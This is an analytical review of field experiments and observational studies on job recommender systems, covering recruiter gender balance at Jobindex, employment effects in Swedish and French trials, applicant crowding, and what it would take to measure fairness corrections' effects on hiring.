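Recruiters sometimes make a list fairer. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* reports that when recruiters at the Danish job portal Jobindex searched without recommendations, the candidates they contacted were closer to an equal gender split than those they had viewed.

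## What has been measured on live platforms?

In studies on live platforms, Danish recruiters contacted a more even mix of men and women than their recommender suggested. Large experiments in Sweden and France found that job recommendations had small effects on employment. Apparently no one has published a randomized experiment that tested a fairness correction and counted hires by group.

### Whom recruiters contacted at Jobindex

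*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* gives the most detailed account of recruiters' choices by gender. Kaya and Bogers analysed 58,765 jobs that recruiters at the Danish job portal Jobindex completed between April 2023 and July 2025. For each job, the system recommended 100 candidates. Recruiters could look through these or skip them and search more than 180,000 CVs themselves. On average, they viewed about 106 candidates per job and contacted 23. The search results hid names, photos, dates of birth and gender.

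For each of the 27 months, the researchers divided women's selection rate by men's, then averaged these selection-rate ratios. To compare the recommender with the recruiters, they counted only as many of its top candidates for each job as the recruiter contacted. The average ratio was 0.699, so a woman with a CV in the database was about 70% as likely as a man to be one of those top candidates. The table shows the same ratio for the recruiters' choices.

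| Candidates the recruiter | Jobs where she skipped the recommendations | Jobs where she checked them first |
|---|---|---|
| Viewed in a list | 0.687 | 0.734 |
| Clicked on | 0.693 | 0.783 |
| Contacted | 0.813 | 0.854 |

With or without the recommender's help, recruiters contacted a more even mix of women and men than it would have chosen, and a more even mix than they had viewed. Among candidates who had appeared on the screen, recruiters contacted women 16% to 18% more often than men, a figure calculated by dividing the ratio for contacts by the ratio for views.

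Kaya and Bogers suggest that closer attention leads to fairer choices. Another possibility is that the search engine and the recommender both rank women too low. The women who still appear would then be better matches on average than the men ranked near them, so a recruiter who picked the best candidates would contact more of the women. Recruiters may also try to balance their lists, but with gender hidden in the search results, they would have to guess it from other details.

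Differences between recruiters explained only 2.7% of the variation in the ratio, so the gap does not come from a few recruiters with unusual habits.

### Did the recommendations make recruiters fairer?

The ratio for contacts was 0.041 higher when recruiters had checked the recommendations. (The paper's text gives this difference as 0.063, which does not match its table.) Kaya and Bogers conclude that people and AI together produce the fairest lists. But recruiters did not choose at random which jobs' recommendations to check. They decided partly by each job's industry and how difficult the job seemed.

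The recommender's own lists suggest that this choice matters. Its top candidates had a ratio of 0.710 in the jobs where recruiters checked them, compared with 0.699 over all jobs. If the overall figure is roughly an average weighted by the number of jobs, the ratio for the skipped jobs was about 0.68. The same calculation for all 100 recommended candidates gives 0.66 for checked jobs and 0.61 for skipped ones. The two sets of jobs therefore differed by 0.03 to 0.05 before any recruiter had made a choice. That is about as large as the difference in contacts, so checking the recommendations may have had no effect.

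Candidates whom recruiters found by searching after they had checked the recommendations were the most even group in the study, with a ratio of 0.876, compared with 0.791 for candidates contacted from the recommended list. Kaya and Bogers think that seeing the recommendations improved the later search, but the same pattern could arise just because the search came second. Suppose 12 men and 8 women are suitable for a job, and the recruiter contacts 8 of the men and 4 of the women from the recommended list. Only 4 men and 4 women are left to find, so her later search looks balanced, even though she has contacted the same 20 people she would have found without the list.

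In the jobs where recruiters checked the recommendations, the ratio also rose over time and the recommended lists became more even. Nobody retrained the recommender, so a change in the vacancies or the available CVs is a likelier cause than the researchers' suggestion that recruiters learned to work with the system.

Jobindex could settle the question by hiding the recommendations for a random half of its jobs.

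### Fewer women contacted, or fewer women qualified?

The reference pool for these ratios was every CV available that month, regardless of occupation, so the ratios also reflect who trains for which job. A ratio of 0.699 could result from the recommender underrating women, from many of the vacancies being in male-dominated fields, or from both.

The mix of vacancies is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because recruiters contacted women at a lower rate than men in 74 of 87 job categories. The ratio of women's contact rate to men's was 0.59 for electricians and 0.87 for nurses and midwives. Women had the higher rate in the other 13 categories, including medical secretaries (2.43), most of whom are women, and executives and board members (1.39), most of whom are men. However, software assigned the CVs to categories, and people in the same category can have very different qualifications. For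 example, a newly trained electrician counts the same as one with 20 years of experience.

Missing data on gender is a smaller problem. About 41% of the people in the database had stated their gender. The researchers inferred it from first names for another 36%, a method that made very few errors in tests. The gender of the rest remained unknown. The main patterns also held among people who had stated their gender.

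About 15% of the candidates whom recruiters contacted replied positively, 14% replied negatively and the rest did not reply. Jobs for which recruiters contacted more women relative to men had almost the same share of positive replies as other jobs, so there is no sign that contacting more women wasted recruiters' time. The study does not report replies by gender, and Jobindex does not learn which candidates get the job.

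### Recommending candidates to employers

Horton (2017), in *The effects of algorithmic labor market recommendations*, tested whether recommending workers to employers increased hiring in an online labour market. Employers in the treatment group received algorithmic recommendations of workers they could invite to apply. They filled technical vacancies, such as those in computer programming, 20% more often than employers in the control group. For example, if the control group filled 50 of every 100 technical vacancies, the treatment group would have filled 60.

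The recommendations worked best for vacancies that were likely to attract few applicants. An earlier draft, Horton (2012), put the increase for technical vacancies at nearly 17% and found no effect for non-technical ones. It suggests that help is more valuable for technical vacancies because their candidates cost more to screen.

This is strong evidence that changing which candidates an employer notices can change whether anyone is hired. It is much weaker evidence about who is hired, because the fill rate counts filled vacancies regardless of who fills them. The workers employers recruited through the recommendations were also statistically indistinguishable from those they recruited on their own. An ordinary recommender may therefore help employers find more of the people they already look for, without widening the range of people they hire.

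### Job recommendations on Sweden's largest job board

Le Barbanchon, Hensvik and Rathelot (2023), in *How can AI improve search and matching?*, tested a job recommender on Platsbanken, the job board of the Swedish public employment service. The experiment ran from April 2021 to March 2022 and included 1.9 million users and 605,000 vacancies. The recommender suggested jobs to each user based on what people who had clicked on the same advertisements had viewed. It used no demographic data and no fairness correction.

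The researchers randomly chose half of the users to see recommendations and, separately, half of the vacancies to be eligible for recommendation. The system still generated a list for every user, so the researchers could compare the same kind of match with and without a visible recommendation.

| Outcome | Effect of seeing recommendations |
|---|---|
| Clicks on recommended jobs | 44% more |
| Applications to recommended jobs | 31% more |
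| Clicks on all jobs | 0.4% more |
| Applications to all jobs | No significant change |
| Share of users with any earnings afterwards | 0.4 percentage points higher (0.7%) |

Most of the extra activity on recommended jobs replaced activity elsewhere, but employment still rose by a statistically significant amount from a baseline of 60.5%. The researchers measured employment using official records for users registered with the employment service, so they did not have to rely on employers to report hires.

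Recommending a particular vacancy raised a person's chance of working for that employer by about 10% in relative terms, from a baseline of only about 0.04%. The increase includes people who moved from one job to another that they could have got anyway, so it does not mean that employment rose by 10%.

Employers whose vacancies could appear as recommendations received about 2% more applications, but the researchers found no significant increase in the number of people they hired. The researchers note that an effect on hiring could have been too small to detect because most firms had vacancies in both groups.

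### Two approaches in France

In *The Potential of Recommender Systems for Directing Job Search*, Behaghel, Dromundo and colleagues (2024) tested recommending employers instead of vacancies. The French public employment service runs a website that predicts which firms will hire, whether or not they have advertised a job. The researchers emailed about 500,000 job seekers links to specific firms and compared them with about 300,000 who received no email.

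The emails had no significant effect on the overall chance of finding a job. The chance of finding a short-term contract rose by 0.14 percentage points from a baseline of about 15%, a relative increase of 1% that could be random variation. But recommending a firm to a person raised their chance of being hired there by 18%.

The main obstacle to raising employment was that few job seekers followed the advice. They applied to about 7% of the recommended firms, up from an estimated 6% without the email. When they did apply to these firms, about one in 143 applications led to a job, compared with an estimated one in 386 if they had applied across all the firms on the website.

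Bied, Caillou and colleagues (2026), in *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get*, asked instead what a job recommender should aim for. A system that ranks jobs by a person's stated wishes may recommend attractive jobs that she has almost no chance of getting. A system that ranks them by the chance of being hired may recommend jobs she does not want. In the researchers' model, the value of recommending a job depends on both:

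value = chance that she applies × chance of being hired if she applies × average gain when she applies

The two simpler rankings produced very different lists. The best job by stated wishes ranked 4,403rd on average by predicted hiring, and the best job by predicted hiring ranked 2,027th by stated wishes. The median chance of success was about 2% for recommendations based on stated wishes and 6% for those based on predicted hiring.

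The researchers compared several systems in two randomised trials, in March 2022 and June 2023. Altogether, 49,920 job seekers followed a link in an email and saw ten recommendations each. In the first trial, a system that gave equal weight to the two rankings received about 15% more clicks than the one based on stated wishes. In the second, systems that also learned from past applications received about twice as many applications as the one based on stated wishes.

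These trials cannot show whether recommendations increase employment, because every participant received them. They also produced too few hires for a reliable comparison, with only three in the first trial. In the second, one mixed system produced about three times as many hires per recommendation as the system based on stated wishes, but the evidence for this difference was weak. The researchers describe the outcomes as preregistered, yet the registry entry for the second trial, *Designing Job Recommendation Algorithms for Job Seekers* (Bied, 2025), is dated September 2025, more than two years after the trial.

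Under this model, an employer's discrimination can change which job the system ranks first for a woman, though the trials did not test this. Suppose job A would improve a person's situation by €600 a month and job B by €300, and that the person is equally likely to apply for either. If a man has a 2% chance of getting A and a 6% chance of getting B, their expected values are €12 and €18, so the system puts B first. If the employer offering B hires women half as often as equally qualified men, a woman with the same CV has a 3% chance of getting B. Its expected value for her is €9, so the system puts A first.

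A system that gave a man and a woman identical lists would treat them equally but send her more often to an employer likely to reject her. A system that served each person's immediate interests would spare her some rejections, but the employer would receive fewer applications from women. The French hiring model could learn such differences between men and women directly, because the researchers list sex among its inputs. MUSE, the recommender in the offline audit, did not receive gender.

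### Do recommendations crowd applicants onto the same jobs?

A recommendation can help one person at another's expense. If a system sends 50 extra applicants to a vacancy that one person will fill, it may change who gets the job without adding to employment. Similarly, if a platform tries to correct unfairness by showing the same few well-paid vacancies to thousands more women, many of them will be competing with one another.

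The Swedish experiment measured crowding by looking at users who saw no recommendations. These users applied at the same rate to vacancies that the system could recommend to others and to vacancies that it could not. But their chance of getting a job was about 1.5% lower at the vacancies it could recommend, where they faced more competition from people who had seen the recommendations.

Le Barbanchon and colleagues then divided the net effect on employment in the jobs on users' lists, an increase of about 2%, into its causes:

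| Cause | Contribution to employment in listed jobs |
|---|---|
| More applications | +3.1 percentage points |
| Lower success rate of the extra applications | -1.0 point |
| More competition | Less than 0.1 point lost |

Crowding was therefore a minor problem, possibly in part because each user received a personal list. The researchers had also excluded the most popular vacancies, those with more than 200 clicks in the previous 30 days. The recommendations had larger effects on employment for less popular vacancies.

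As a further check, the researchers showed no recommended vacancies in some local labour markets. Vacancies that the system could not recommend received slightly fewer clicks in markets with recommendations than in those without, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Behaghel and colleagues designed their French recommendations to limit crowding. They assumed that a firm would not hire one more person for every extra applicant, so they spread job seekers across firms to maximise the expected number of hires. The results suggest that each application was less likely to succeed when a firm received more applications, although the estimate was imprecise. The 2026 French study ranked jobs separately for each person and did not model competition.

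Crowding can be much worse when advice is less personal. Behaghel's team cite a Danish study in which telling job seekers about vacancies in their own and related occupations helped them, but displaced other job seekers considerably when most people in a local labour market received the information. A small trial can miss this effect, because a few hundred extra applicants hardly change the competition for jobs in a large city.

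### Who benefited from job recommendations?

The Swedish study found no significant difference between the effects on men and women, but similar effects can leave inequality unchanged. For example, if recommendations raise employment from 62% to 62.4% among men and from 59% to 59.4% among women, the gap remains 3 percentage points. The recommendations could also have led men and women to different kinds of jobs, since the system learned from the clicks of similar users.

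A recommendation raised the chance of working for the recommended employer by about 20% for people who had not finished secondary school and for people who were unemployed at the start, roughly twice the average effect. An ordinary recommender can therefore help people with weaker job prospects, even without a correction designed for that purpose. They may benefit more because they have fewer other ways to hear about suitable jobs, but the experiment did not test this explanation.

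In France, Behaghel's team found limited evidence that the emails helped women, more educated people and the long-term unemployed more than others, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant. The result for education points in the opposite direction from Sweden's, so a recommender may not help the same groups everywhere.

The main results of the 2026 French trials do not include effects by gender, so a system that received more applications overall could have achieved this mainly by serving one gender better.

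### The trial of gender-blind wage suggestions

One live experiment changed an algorithm to reduce a gender gap, but no results have been published. *Algorithmic Bias and the Effects of Gender-Blind Wage Suggestions* (Chiplunkar, 2025) is a registered trial with a job platform that suggests a wage range when an employer writes an advertisement. The platform lets employers state that they want only women, and its algorithm took that preference into account when suggesting a wage.

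The trial covered 14,199 job advertisements that sought only women and randomly assigned them to three groups. Employers in the first group received the usual suggestion, those in the second received one based on comparable advertisements for men, and those in the third received none. The researchers planned to measure the wages and requirements that employers posted, and the number and qualifications of applicants. They planned to use applications as a proxy for hiring, so even complete results would not show who got the jobs.

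The pilot ran from 24 February to 31 March 2022. The platform's priorities then changed, and it stopped communicating before the full trial could begin. The researchers registered the study in July 2025. The registry entry lists no findings, paper or public data.

A change that looks fair can increase inequality once people respond to it, as a test at the recruitment website Hired shows. According to Quartz's *A website had a novel idea to fix the gender pay gap*, the company showed candidates the distribution of salaries for people like them before they stated the pay they wanted. Women tended to place themselves in the lower half and men with comparable skills in the upper half. Women who saw the data asked for 9.3% less than men did, a wider gap than among candidates who had not seen it.

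### What would it take to count hires by group?

None of the live experiments measured how a fairness correction affects hiring. LinkedIn tested a correction but did not report messages by gender. The Swedish researchers measured employment by gender, and Horton measured hiring by employers, but neither study tested a fairness correction.

Sample size is one obstacle to measuring effects on hiring. Suppose women receive 40% of the jobs filled through an ordinary candidate ranking, and re-ranking would raise their share to 42%. Researchers would need about 9,500 hires from each ranking to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. Most employment platforms would take a long time to record that many, and those that do not learn who was hired would first need another source of data. The Swedish study identified who was hired by linking its users to official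 employment records.

The two groups in such an experiment can also affect each other. Suppose two groups of recruiters each hire 25 women a month from the same pool of female engineers. The platform then re-ranks candidates for one group, and that group starts hiring 30. If the five extra women would otherwise have gone to the other group, that group hires 20. The experiment would show 50% more women hired with re-ranking, although the two groups together still hire 50 women a month.

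A platform could avoid this error by randomising whole local labour markets instead of individual recruiters, so that either all recruiters in a city would see re-ranked lists or none would. Comparing how many men and women found jobs in the two groups of cities would show whether re-ranking had changed who was hired overall or only which employer hired them.
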